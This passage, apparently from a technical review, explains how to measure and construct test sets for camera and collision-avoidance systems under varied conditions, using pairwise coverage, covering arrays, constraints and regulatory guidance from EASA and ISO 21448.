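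Human sight can set the minimum severity that a model should handle, though it is a poor upper limit. If people can still recognize what a degraded image shows, the image contains enough information for the correct answer, and missing information doesn't excuse a model's error. Beyond that range, the tester can derive the requirement from the car's task, such as detecting a pedestrian while the car still has room to stop, and take the correct answer from a simulator or a clear recording of the same scene. Whether the system can recover that answer then depends on all the data it receives, including lidar data.

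SenseWeather supports this reply. Ke and colleagues trained programs to restore degraded camera pictures, with and without depth and infrared data. With one of the two restoration programs, the detector Grounding DINO scored 35.7% on pictures restored from the camera alone and 41.1% when the program also used depth and infrared. It scored 42.1% on clear pictures. The depth and infrared data evidently contained information about the objects that the program had not recovered from the camera picture. The average gain was largest in fog, at about seven percentage points, and there was none in snow. However, all the sensors were simulated, and real lidar loses some returns in fog, so the gain on the road could be smaller.

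### How often generators produce invalid inputs

Human judges can also check whether generated inputs are valid. Riccio and Tonella did this for five generators that search for pictures a classifier gets wrong. The generators worked on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and ImageNet photographs, and produced 1,080 pictures in total. Each picture started as a "5" or a pizza, and the classifier had labelled it as something else. The study recruited 220 people online, and two of them judged each picture.

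Two automatic validators checked the same pictures. Each contains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns from the same data as the classifier, so it rebuilds unfamiliar pictures badly. The validator rejects a picture if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. The validators accepted 84% of the pictures and matched people's judgments in 78% of cases.

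A valid picture can still have the wrong label. Among the house numbers that people accepted as valid, only 38% on average still showed a 5, and for one generator, Sinvad, only 9% did. If a changed picture shows a 1 and the classifier outputs "1", the generator records a failure because it keeps the original label. Most of the reported failures on house numbers were therefore not shown to be failures. Riccio and Tonella also left out pictures on which the two judges disagreed, about a quarter to a third of the house numbers, so the study probably understates how many were ambiguous.

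The validators wrongly accepted some pictures and wrongly rejected others. On ImageNet they accepted everything, including Sinvad pictures that people saw as a meaningless patchwork. On handwritten digits they accepted only 35% of the pictures from DeepXplore, while people accepted 81%. The original digits all have a black background, which DeepXplore had often made slightly grey.

These rates don't apply to fog or rain, because the generators in the study searched for mistakes and most of the pictures were of single digits. The false rejections still matter for weather tests, because this kind of validator measures how closely a picture resembles the training data. If the pedestrian camera's training data contain no fog, the validator may reject the good foggy pictures the tester wants and accept clear pictures with the wrong label.

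A tester can also train the validator on real degraded pictures, but people still need to check some of the results. If a person examines 300 randomly chosen pictures and finds none invalid, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the set are invalid. The tester has to sample each important condition separately, because most of the pictures of fog at night could be unusable even if the set as a whole has almost no errors.

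## Measuring coverage of conditions and their combinations

A test set can consist entirely of valid, correctly labelled pictures and still leave out the weather in which the model fails. Whether a coverage figure reveals this gap depends on the list it is measured against. For the pedestrian camera, the same nine pictures can cover 100% of the pairs of levels but only 8% of the whole conditions.

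### Levels, pairs and conditions

The shortest list contains each level at least once. The camera's five factors have 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 13 levels, and three pictures can include all of them because no factor has more than three. But if fog appears only under a high sun, the tester learns nothing about fog with a low sun. The longest list contains all 108 combinations. That is feasible here, but not for the 22 York factors, which have more than 80 million.

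A compromise is *t*-way coverage. The tester chooses a number *t* and lists every combination of levels of any *t* factors:

*C*ₜ = (different *t*-way combinations in the test set) / (all possible *t*-way combinations)

To count the possible combinations, the tester takes each group of *t* factors, multiplies their numbers of levels, and adds up the products. The camera's five factors form ten pairs, which give

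9 + 6 + 9 + 6 + 6 + 9 + 6 + 6 + 4 + 6 = 67 pairs of levels.

For example, the first 9 is three temperatures times three kinds of precipitation. A test set with 50 of the 67 pairs has a pairwise coverage of 75%. The formula gives the coverage of single levels when *t* = 1 and of whole conditions when *t* = 5.

### Nine tests for 67 pairs

Each picture contains ten pairs of levels, so covering all 67 pairs takes far fewer than 67 pictures. It takes at least nine, because temperature and precipitation have nine combinations and each picture shows only one. If every combination is allowed, including snow in hot weather, nine pictures are enough.

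The set contains each combination of temperature *T* and precipitation *P* once, with *T* numbered from 0 (cold) to 2 (hot) and *P* from 0 (dry) to 2 (snow). The light is (*T* + *P*) mod 3, where 0 is high sun, 1 is low sun and 2 is night. There is fog when *T* = *P*, and the lens is wet when (*T*, *P*) is (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) or (2, 0).

| Test | Temperature | Precipitation | Visibility | Light | Lens |
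|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cold | dry | fog | high sun | wet |
| 2 | cold | rain | clear | low sun | wet |
| 3 | cold | snow | clear | night | clean |
| 4 | mild | dry | clear | low sun | clean |
| 5 | mild | rain | fog | night | clean |
| 6 | mild | snow | clear | high sun | wet |
| 7 | hot | dry | clear | night | wet |
| 8 | hot | rain | clear | high sun | clean |
| 9 | hot | snow | fog | low sun | clean |

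The remainder rule pairs each temperature with all three kinds of light, and does the same for each kind of precipitation. The three fog tests together include every level of temperature, precipitation, light and lens, and so do the six clear tests. The four wet-lens tests together include every level of the other factors, as do the five clean-lens tests.

A covering array is a table of this kind in which every *t*-way combination occurs at least once. The nine tests form a covering array for *t* = 2, but their coverage falls quickly as *t* increases.

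| *t* | Possible combinations | Tests needed, at least | Combinations in the nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 3 | 13 (100%) |
| 2 | 67 | 9 | 67 (100%) |
| 3 | 171 | 27 | 90 (53%) |
| 4 | 216 | 54 | 45 (21%) |
| 5 | 108 | 108 | 9 (8%) |

For larger problems, testers use programs such as PICT and ACTS. ACTS first covers the combinations of the first *t* factors. It then brings in the other factors one at a time, adding tests when the existing ones can't cover all the new combinations. In the camera example, it would start with the nine combinations of temperature and precipitation, then fill in the columns for light, visibility and lens. The savings increase with the number of factors, because the number of pairwise tests grows roughly with the logarithm of that number, while the number of full combinations grows exponentially.

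### Why combinations matter

If every degradation added its own fixed amount to the error rate, testing each one separately would be enough. The interaction measures how far two degradations depart from this:

interaction = *E*(both) − *E*(only the first) − *E*(only the second) + *E*(neither)

Suppose the pedestrian camera misses 5% of pedestrians with a clean lens and a high sun, 12% with a wet lens alone, 9% with a low sun alone, and 40% with both. The wet lens adds 7 percentage points and the low sun adds 4, so their separate effects predict a miss rate of 16%. The real rate is 24 points higher:

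40 − 12 − 9 + 5 = 24

A crew that used a wet lens only under a high sun, and a clean lens whenever the sun was low, would have covered both the wet lens and the low sun but missed the problem that appears when they occur together.

The interaction can be negative even when the two degradations together cause a very high error rate. If they cause miss rates of 60% and 70% on their own, and the miss rate with neither is 5%, adding their separate effects to that 5% gives 125%. The rate with both can't exceed 100%, so the interaction is −25 percentage points or lower. A tester should therefore report the four error rates along with the interaction.

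Hsiang and Chen (2024) compared single and paired degradations in *Development of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification*. A detector trained on clean city pictures scored 68.3% on a test set with fog, raindrops or clusters of faulty pixels applied one at a time, and 40.8% on a set that combined them in pairs. On motorway pictures, the score fell from 82.7% to 61.4%.

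As with SpaceDG's mixtures, the strengths in the single and paired sets don't match, so this drop doesn't measure an interaction. The paired set used only dense fog, with a visibility of 42.5 or 27.5 metres, whereas the single set apparently also contained much thinner fog. Fog density alone had a large effect. In city pictures with no other degradation, the score was 75.5% when visibility was 200 metres, 43.7% at 50 metres and 6.9% at 20 metres.

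Measuring an interaction also takes many more pictures than covering it. With 100 pedestrians in each of the four conditions, the 24-point interaction in the camera example would have a 95% margin of error of about 14 points.

### What pairwise coverage misses

The case for small values of *t* comes from ordinary software, where studies found that many past faults involved only one factor or a combination of two. For example, a programmer may have forgotten to handle a file that is both empty and locked, and one test with that pair reliably reveals the mistake. Perception models have no code branches for such cases, and nobody has established that their failures rarely involve three factors.

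A pairwise set can miss a failure that requires three factors. The nine tests include fog with a wet lens only under a high sun, so they would not reveal a camera failure that occurs only when fog, a wet lens and a low sun are combined. Covering every three-way combination would take at least 27 tests.

As with whole conditions, a single picture of a pair can easily fail to reveal a problem. Test 2 is the only one that combines a low sun with a wet lens. If the model misses the pedestrian in it, the tester can't tell which of the picture's ten pairs caused the miss without changing one factor at a time.

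Nor does pairwise coverage require any variation within a level, so pictures of thin fog alone can still cover every pair that includes fog.

### Pairwise coverage of driving datasets

*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, by Gladisch and colleagues at Bosch (2020), applies pairwise coverage to a scene in which a child crosses the road in front of a car. An expert described the scene with ten factors, including the time of day, the state of the road surface and the pedestrian's contrast with the background. The levels of these factors give 11,520 combinations, or 9,216 after one constraint on road reflections. The test generator PICT covered the 321 possible pairs of levels with 21 tests. Any pairwise set needs at least 20, because the road surface has five levels and the time of day has four. Covering combinations of three levels took 73 tests,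 and combinations of four took 210.

The team's eight existing scenes covered 175 of the 321 pairs, or 54.5%. PICT generated 15 more tests to cover the remaining pairs, for a total of 23. Reusing the existing scenes required six fewer new tests than starting from scratch would have.

Gladisch and colleagues also drew tests at random to imitate untargeted data collection. Sets of 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs, sets of 50 missed about three, and even sets of 100 sometimes missed one or two. Data collected from real driving would probably miss more pairs, since fog and ice occur much less often than dry, clear weather.

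Test lists also grow during development. In a larger model of roads and lanes, PICT covered 6,604 pairs with 420 tests. The team then added road friction as a new factor with four levels. Covering the new pairs took 63 extra tests if all the old tests had normal friction. If the old tests had random friction values, they already covered every new pair in nine of ten trials, and the tenth needed only one extra test. Varying and recording conditions that aren't yet on the list can reduce the number of tests that have to be added later.

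Finally, the team audited two public datasets, Cityscapes and Audi's A2D2, which contain street pictures with a class label for every pixel. The datasets had no detailed records of conditions, so the team used each class, such as "tunnel" or "bicycle", as a factor with two values: present in a picture or absent.

| Dataset | Pictures | Classes | Possible pairs | Pairwise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
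| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| A2D2 | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

In principle, 13 well-chosen pictures could cover all 2,244 pairs for Cityscapes, but more than two thousand recorded pictures did not. Some gaps are real, such as the lack of any tunnel in the validation set. Others hardly matter, such as those caused by the class for the recording car itself. The car appears in every training picture, so every pair that requires its absence counts as missing.

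The audit shows that a tester can check a large dataset quickly. However, the audit's percentages measure which objects appear together, not the weather, so a dataset recorded only on dry afternoons could have the same coverage. To audit the pedestrian camera's data for its 67 pairs, a tester would need a record of the temperature, precipitation, visibility, light and state of the lens for every picture.

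### Combining image transformations

Researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used covering arrays to decide how to alter pictures. Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested three models that calculate a steering angle from camera pictures:

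1. They chose 19 pictures from a recorded drive, each with a different range of steering angles.
2. They prepared seven transformations with ten settings each: blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scale, shear and translation.
3. For each picture, they kept only the settings that, applied alone, changed each model's steering angle by no more than 2.5 degrees. Between 16 and 50 of the 70 settings remained.
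4. They generated a pairwise set from these settings, which gave 33 to 126 altered versions of each picture.
5. They counted a failure when an altered version changed a model's steering angle by more than a threshold of 2.5, 5 or 7.5 degrees.

Results varied widely between models. For one picture with 121 altered versions, the model Autumn failed on 29 and the model Chauffeur on 95. At the 2.5-degree threshold, a third model, Rambo, had no failures for eight of the 19 pictures, while Chauffeur failed on more than half of the versions for seven pictures.

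Since every setting was harmless alone, testing the settings separately would have missed all these failures. But the failures don't necessarily show that the transformations interact. A test may apply all seven, and if each changes the model's steering angle by one degree, the changes can add up to seven degrees without any interaction. The filter in step 3 also removed any single degradation that was enough to mislead a model, though a safety tester would want to know about those first. None of the transformations darkens the picture or adds fog or rain, and rotating or shifting a picture can change the correct steering angle.

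To deal with that last problem, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also compared the three models with one another. Their results, added up over all 19 pictures, show that the models differed by more than 2.5 degrees on 85% of the 2,046 altered versions, and by more than 7.5 degrees on 32%. The transformations didn't cause some of this disagreement, since the models' answers already differed by more than five degrees on one unaltered picture.

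A follow-up, *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2021), compared the pairwise sets with DeepTest, a program that combines transformations to activate as many of a model's neurons as possible. Pictures were sampled at random from each pairwise set so that both methods had the same number. The samples activated more neurons than DeepTest's pictures did for 18 of the 19 original pictures with Rambo, and for all 19 with Chauffeur.

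The comparison used DeepTest's cumulative method rather than its guided search for high neuron coverage, because the search can produce invalid images. It also did not count failures, and activating more neurons does not necessarily reveal more of them. The researchers left a comparison with random combinations for later, so their results don't show whether the covering array itself helped.

### Asking for more than one picture

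Pairwise coverage requires only one picture for each pair of levels, which is a very low requirement. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) proposes *k*-projection coverage, which lets the tester require more. The tester gives each combination of *k* levels a weight, and full coverage requires at least as many data points for each combination as its weight. If *k* is 2 and every weight is 1, this is the same as pairwise coverage.

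*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the weights can reflect how important each combination is, but someone has to justify them. A tester could derive them from the failure rate that the test should reveal. If the model misses one pedestrian in ten in some combination, 29 independent pictures will include at least one miss with a probability of about 95%, since 1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95. Twenty-nine consecutive frames of the same pedestrian would also satisfy a weight of 29, although they show little more than one frame does. Rules that exclude combinations make the smallest test set harder to find, and Cheng and colleagues turn that search into an integer programming problem.

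Useless tests can also produce a high coverage figure. Cui and colleagues combined single-level and pairwise coverage into one score and selected 100 events from a pool of 1,219 simulated traffic events, 690 of which were simulator artefacts. Selecting for coverage alone gave a score of 24%, but 58 of the 100 events were artefacts and only 17 were valid failures. When the selection also took risk, realism and artefacts into account, the coverage score was 23%, with 99 valid failures and no artefacts. The second selection had an unfair advantage because it used the same kind of information that was later used to judge it. Still, the figures support their proposal to count valid runs separately.

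### Situation coverage

Researchers at the University of York use "situation coverage" to mean the share of a defined set of external situations that a system's tests include. Unlike code coverage, it does not depend on how the software works inside. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) applies the measure to a simulated drone that inspects a mine. Five factors with two levels each give 2⁵ = 32 situations: whether the drone has to turn a corner, something blocks its path, it flies near a wall, the mine is lit, and a person is present. The program generates situations at random, marks them in a grid, and checks whether the drone collides or fails to slow down near a person.

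In total darkness, the drone flew round a corner and then hit a bar. Proma and colleagues also inserted three faults, including a three-second delay in detecting people, and each caused a violation that the program detected. This shows that the safety checks work on three known faults, but not that tests with higher situation coverage find more faults.

The grid omits the dust, moisture, airflow and methane that the team includes in its description of the mine, and it has no light level between normal and total darkness. Proma and colleagues acknowledge that the range of possible situations is unlimited and that their approach can't determine how much testing is enough. They also define the final percentage as tested situations divided by generated situations. A program that generates five of the 32 possible situations and tests all five would therefore score 100%, so dividing by 32 would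 be safer. Filling the grid at random is also slow, because a program that can draw the same situation twice needs about 130 runs on average to include all 32.

### Measures for continuous factors

Dividing continuous factors into levels discards information. Geometric measures instead treat each picture as a point in a space with one axis per factor, then estimate how much of the space the points cover. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews three such measures that Hirschle and colleagues had examined.

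The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points, like a rubber band stretched around pins. Coverage is the hull's volume divided by the volume of the ODD. With visibility and the sun's altitude as the two axes, four pictures at the corners give 100% coverage even if there are none in between. The hull is also hard to compute with many factors. An input outside the hull isn't necessarily unusual. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) notes that ordinary test pictures lie outside the hull of a model's training pictures when the axes are pixel values.

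Another way to measure coverage is to draw a sphere around each point and count the space inside the spheres as covered. The result depends on the radius. Suppose ten pictures have visibilities spread over a range of 1,000 metres. If overlaps count repeatedly, coverage is 20% when each picture covers 10 metres on either side and 200% when each covers 100 metres. Counting overlaps once and ignoring space outside the range would cap coverage at 100%, but the choice of radius would still be arbitrary.

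Kernel density estimation replaces the spheres with smooth bumps, each highest at its own point, and averages them to estimate how densely the pictures fill each region. Coverage can then be measured as the share of the space where the density exceeds a minimum. Hirschle and colleagues found this more practical with many factors. It also shows where pictures are sparse. Its weakness is that the result depends on the width of the bumps. If a tester has many pictures at visibilities of 100 and 300 metres and none in between, wide bumps hide the gap that narrow ones would reveal.

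All three measures also require factors to be on a common scale, so the tester has to decide how many degrees of sun altitude count as much as 100 metres of visibility. The measures don't naturally handle categorical factors, such as the kind of precipitation.

Stefani and colleagues therefore return to levels, but use many narrow ones and require the data to include every possible combination. In their example, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, relative altitude has 100 levels, the vertical speed of each of the two aircraft has 32, and the time to closest approach has 60. These four factors alone have 6.1 million combinations. The recorded data contained 1.97 million rows, too few to cover every combination even if each row had a different one, so the team first had to reduce the number of combinations required.

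### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, which replaced ISO/PAS 21448 in 2022, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A manufacturer has to show that the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable, and provide evidence that the remaining risk from unknown ones is too. The standard does not prescribe a value of *t* or a coverage percentage, so the manufacturer has to set and justify its own targets.

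A *t*-way measure can add evidence only about known conditions. To look for unknown ones, a tester can measure how much of the recorded data fits the list of known conditions. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by De Gelder and colleagues, one for how much of the ODD the recordings cover and one for how much of the recorded driving the catalogue of scenarios covers. If 300 of 10,000 recorded minutes contain smoke, and smoke isn't in the catalogue, the catalogue covers at most 97% of the driving.

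The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning expects the test data to cover the whole ODD with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Completeness means that the combinations are present, and representativeness means that they occur at the right frequencies. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, interpret EASA's objective LM-16 as anticipating pairwise coverage of the ODD's parameters. Their other paper interprets the completeness requirement more strictly, as requiring every combination that remains after the list has been shortened. The nine tests for the pedestrian camera would be complete under the pairwise reading but 8% complete under the stricter one. Stefani and colleagues point out that EASA's guidance does not specify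 how to measure completeness.

EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. It published a Notice of Proposed Amendment for comment on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the notice as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Both papers by Stefani and colleagues, from April and August 2026, still take their coverage requirements from the concept paper. An applicant who plans to rely on pairwise coverage would therefore be wise to agree on the factors, their levels and the value of *t* with the agency before collecting the data.

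## Removing combinations that cannot occur

Two of the nine tests that cover all the pedestrian camera's pairs combine snow with mild or hot weather, so no crew will record them. A program could generate the pictures, but if the model missed the pedestrian in one, the developers would be repairing a failure that can't happen on the road.

Impossible combinations also make the coverage figure misleading. If snow falls only in cold weather and fog never forms in hot weather, real recordings can cover at most 64 of the 67 pairs, or 95.5%. A partly generated set could get the same score by including the three impossible pairs while missing three possible ones, such as fog at night.

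Most of the pairs missing from Cityscapes have a similar explanation. According to *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, three of the 34 classes, including the one for the recording car, had the same value in every training picture. If one class in a pairing never varies, at most two of the four possible value pairs can occur, and if neither varies, only one can. The three classes therefore account for at least 3 × 31 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs. Excluding these classes would raise coverage from 89.8% to about 98%.

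### Where the rules come from

A constraint is a rule that excludes a combination of levels. Logical constraints follow from the definitions of the factors. For example, if one factor is the kind of precipitation and another is the size of the raindrops, a picture without rain can't have a drop size. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual solution of adding a "not applicable" level and requiring it exactly when there is no rain.

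Physical constraints follow from how the world works. The Bosch team's model of a child crossing the road includes one such constraint, that a wet or icy road always shows reflections. It removes a fifth of the combinations but only two of the 323 pairs. The team included the rule only as an illustration, and rough ice under an overcast sky might well be an exception.

Engineers can also write the limits of the operational design domain as constraints, but these exclude conditions that do occur. Wu and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which rule out tests that cannot run, from soft constraints, which rule out tests the tester considers unnecessary. Hard constraints should not exclude combinations that are merely unlikely.

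### From nine tests to eleven

Suppose the pedestrian camera's manufacturer adopts two rules: snow falls only when it is cold, and there is no fog when it is hot. The first rule excludes the pairs mild–snow and hot–snow, and the second excludes hot–fog. Mild–snow and hot–snow each occur in 12 of the 108 conditions, and hot–fog occurs in 18. Six conditions contain both hot–snow and hot–fog, so the rules remove 12 + 12 + 18 − 6 = 36 conditions and leave 72. The number of pairs falls only from 67 to 64.

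With fewer pairs to cover, nine tests might seem more than enough. In fact, the smallest possible set has eleven:

- Snow has to occur with each of the three kinds of light, which takes three tests. All three are cold.
- Mild weather also has to occur with each kind of light, which takes another three tests.
- Hot weather needs three tests for the same reason. No test can serve two of these groups, so there are now nine.
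- Cold weather also has to occur with dry weather and with rain. The three snow tests show neither, and the other six are not cold, so two more tests are necessary.

The following eleven tests cover all 64 pairs, so eleven is also enough.

| Test | Temperature | Precipitation | Visibility | Light | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cold | snow | fog | high sun | clean |
| 2 | cold | snow | clear | low sun | wet |
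| 3 | cold | snow | fog | night | wet |
| 4 | mild | dry | fog | high sun | wet |
| 5 | mild | rain | fog | low sun | clean |
| 6 | mild | dry | clear | night | clean |
| 7 | hot | rain | clear | high sun | wet |
| 8 | hot | dry | clear | low sun | clean |
| 9 | hot | rain | clear | night | wet |
| 10 | cold | dry | clear | high sun | clean |
| 11 | cold | rain | clear | low sun | clean |

A reader can check the table one level at a time. For example, fog appears in tests 1, 3, 4 and 5, which together include cold and mild weather and every level of precipitation, light and lens.

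The set grows because the old one used impossible pictures to cover some pairs. One picture of mild snow under a high sun covered both mild–high sun and snow–high sun, which need separate pictures under the new rules. The snow rule alone causes the increase. With only the fog rule, nine tests would still be enough.

Constraints don't always make the smallest set larger. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, study factors that are either on or off. Without constraints, the smallest pairwise set for *k* such factors has *N* tests, where *N* is the smallest number for which

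*k* ≤ C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉).

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Five factors need six tests, because five tests can handle at most C(4, 3) = 4 factors and six can handle up to C(5, 3) = 10. In one of their examples with five factors, the minimum stays at six with one forbidden pair, falls to five with two, and returns to six with three. The minimum can fall or rise because each forbidden pair leaves one fewer pair to cover but also rules out some useful tests.

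Serra and colleagues also prove that if one factor can be on only when another is, the second must be on in more tests than the first. The snow rule has the same effect on the camera's tests, where cold weather appears in five tests and snow in three.

No such formula exists once arbitrary pairs are forbidden. Finding the smallest set is then NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Most tools therefore look for a small set without proving that it is the smallest.

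### How a tool avoids forbidden combinations

The simplest approach is to generate an ordinary covering array and delete the tests that break a rule. In the camera's original nine tests, this removes test 6 (mild snow) and test 9 (hot snow with fog). Eight possible pairs, including fog with a low sun and snow with a wet lens, appeared only in those two tests, so the remaining seven cover 56 of the 64 possible pairs, or 87.5%. Wu and colleagues call this loss the masking effect. It is worst when the tester doesn't notice that a test never ran and still counts its pairs as covered.

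Kacker, Kuhn and Lei, in *Using Parameter Mapping to Avoid Forbidden Tuples in a Covering Array*, reduce the number of deletions by swapping columns, which does not affect coverage. Swapping can't help here, because any nine-test set contains mild–snow and hot–snow once each. The tester can instead add four tests to the remaining seven:

- mild, dry, clear, high sun, wet lens
- cold, snow, fog, low sun, wet lens
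- cold, snow, clear, high sun, clean lens
- hot, dry, clear, low sun, clean lens

That again makes eleven, so repairing the old set takes no more tests than starting afresh, and the crew can keep seven existing pictures.

A tester can also merge the factors that the rules link. Temperature, precipitation and visibility have 12 permitted combinations, which could become the levels of one new factor. The tester could then use an ordinary tool without giving it the rules, but would need at least 12 × 3 = 36 tests to combine this factor with every kind of light. Wu and colleagues report that such methods work for a few simple rules but tend to produce larger test sets.

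Most modern tools check the rules while they build the tests. The result is a constrained covering array, in which every test obeys the rules and every permitted *t*-way combination occurs at least once. One way is to keep a list of forbidden combinations. Kacker, Kuhn and Lei, in *Constraint Handling In Combinatorial Test Generation Using Forbidden Tuples*, list only the minimal ones. If hot–snow is on the list, for instance, "hot, snow, wet lens" is redundant. The tool checks even partly filled-in tests against the list.

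The list must also include combinations that no single rule excludes but several rules together do. Suppose the camera will operate in a northern region where the sun is never high in cold weather, and the tester adds that as a third rule. No rule mentions snow with a high sun, but every picture needs a temperature. Snow excludes mild and hot, and a high sun excludes cold, so no temperature is left and the combination is impossible. The third rule therefore removes two pairs, reducing the total from 64 to 62. A tool that missed the implied constraint would search for a test that doesn't exist, or report a gap that no test can fill.

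Other tools use a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true. Each tool creates a true-or-false variable for each level, such as "it is cold", and adds rules that each factor has exactly one level and that no test contains a forbidden combination. Before adding a level to a partial test, it uses the solver to check whether the test can still be completed. This handles implied constraints automatically, because the solver would find no way to complete "snow, high sun".

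Checking constraints can be slow when there are many of them. *An Efficient Algorithm for Constraint Handling in Combinatorial Test Generation* (Kacker, 2013) reports that three improvements to constraint handling made the tool ACTS ten to a hundred times faster for most of the systems in the experiments. Research on constraints has concentrated on how to generate tests that obey them. This is the topic of 106 of the 129 papers that Wu and colleagues reviewed, while only a few concern how to find the constraints or keep them correct.

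### A method from the German Aerospace Center

Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), propose a procedure for turning an ODD into a list of combinations that a manufacturer can actually complete. They wrote it to meet EASA's demand for completeness:

1. Group related factors. The kind and intensity of precipitation could become one factor, if a check shows that the grouping hides no difference that matters for safety.
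2. Sort the dependencies between factors. Deterministic ones follow from physical laws, while stochastic ones are tendencies that only data can reveal.
3. Turn the dependencies into constraints. Deterministic ones can remove combinations that are unreachable or harmless. Stochastic ones can remove very unlikely combinations, but only if the certification authority agrees.
4. Divide each continuous factor into levels, or bins, which should be narrower where the factor matters more for safety.
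5. Compare the completed tests with the remaining combinations and list the gaps. Create tests for them and repeat until none are left.

For the pedestrian camera, step 2 would separate the link between snow and cold from the link between rain and a wet lens. Rain only tends to wet the lens, and a hood may keep it clean, so every combination of rain and lens stays on the list. The last step is probably the most useful in practice. For example, it would list the eight pairs that are missing after the two impossible tests are deleted, which is more useful to the crew than "87.5%".

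Stefani and colleagues tried the procedure on their collision-avoidance example, VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. The data are numbers, not images, and describe an encounter with another aircraft (the intruder): the relative altitude, the two vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the system's previous advice. The previous advice has nine levels, which brings the total to 55,296,000 states.

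The team first reduced two of the variables to one level each. It merged all nine kinds of previous advice, and it merged the intruder's vertical speeds because the intruder did not climb or descend in the simulations. This left 192,000 states.

Two constraints then reduced the list further. The first removes altitude differences that are too large for the aircraft to come dangerously close in the time left. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and a vertical distance of less than 100 feet counts as a near collision. With *τ* seconds left, the largest relevant altitude difference in feet is

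*h*(*τ*) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3*τ*).

Ten seconds before the closest approach, the first constraint keeps only separations of up to 633 feet. At about 26 seconds or more before it, the constraint keeps the whole range of 1,500 feet. The second constraint removes encounters in which the pilot's aircraft is moving vertically away from the intruder. The first constraint removes about a fifth of the 192,000 states and the second removes half of the rest, which leaves 76,416.

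Removing the impossible combinations lowered the coverage of data from earlier simulations from 3.36% (6,455 of 192,000 states) to 2.62% (2,001 of 76,416). The constraints excluded more than two thirds of the states that the simulations had reached. The data did not become worse, and the number of uncovered states fell from 185,545 to 74,415.

### Did the reduction lose anything important?

Stefani and colleagues write that their method reduced the space by about 60% while preserving all safety-relevant combinations. The 60% refers only to the step from 192,000 to 76,416. Collapsing the two variables had already removed 99.7% of the original states, and both variables may be relevant to safety.

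The previous advice is an input that keeps the system from changing its advice every second. Two encounters with the same positions and speeds may therefore call for different advice, depending on whether the system has just told the pilot to climb or to descend. After the collapse, one test covers all nine cases. Stefani and colleagues explain that they wanted to cover the geometry of encounters. That aim is reasonable, but the tests could reach 100% coverage and still miss a fault that appears only after "descend".

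The assumption that the intruder flies level also affects both constraints. With ten seconds left, the first constraint removes a state with an altitude difference of 1,000 feet because the limit is 633 feet. But if the lower aircraft climbs and the upper one descends, each at 3,200 feet per minute, they close 1,067 feet in that time and can collide. Stefani and colleagues note that the formula should use the sum of both vertical speeds when the intruder can climb or descend. The limit would then be 1,167 feet, and the state would be kept.

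They do not mention a similar correction for the second constraint, which depends only on the direction of the pilot's own aircraft. Suppose that aircraft is 300 feet below the intruder and descending at 500 feet per minute, while the intruder descends at 2,000. The constraint classifies the two aircraft as moving apart, but the gap is closing at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and disappears in 12 seconds.

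Even when the intruder flies level, a faulty system could make a harmless encounter dangerous by telling a pilot who is safely descending to climb into the intruder's path. A test of an advisory system should reveal such false alarms, but the second constraint removes the states in which they would occur. Removing every picture without a pedestrian from the camera's test set would be the same mistake, because false positives would go unnoticed.

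The claim is therefore too strong. The altitude constraint is sound for an intruder in level flight, but the paper's ODD includes intruders that climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute. Stefani and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, and their procedure could handle these cases if the team restored the two variables and rewrote the constraints, which would make the list of gaps much longer.

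### Using dependencies to choose *t*

*A Dependency-based Combinatorial Approach for Reducing Effort for Scenario-based Safety Analysis* (Madala, Do and Avalos-Gonzalez, 2021) sets *t*, the number of factors to combine, to the size of the largest group of factors that depend on one another. In its small example, weather affects the condition of the road but neither affects the time of day, so *t* is 2 and 12 tests replace all 36 combinations.

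Another example uses 12 factors from a table in ISO 21448 that together form 169,554,739,200 combinations. A pairwise set needed 266 of them, a three-way set 4,032 and a four-way set 55,075.

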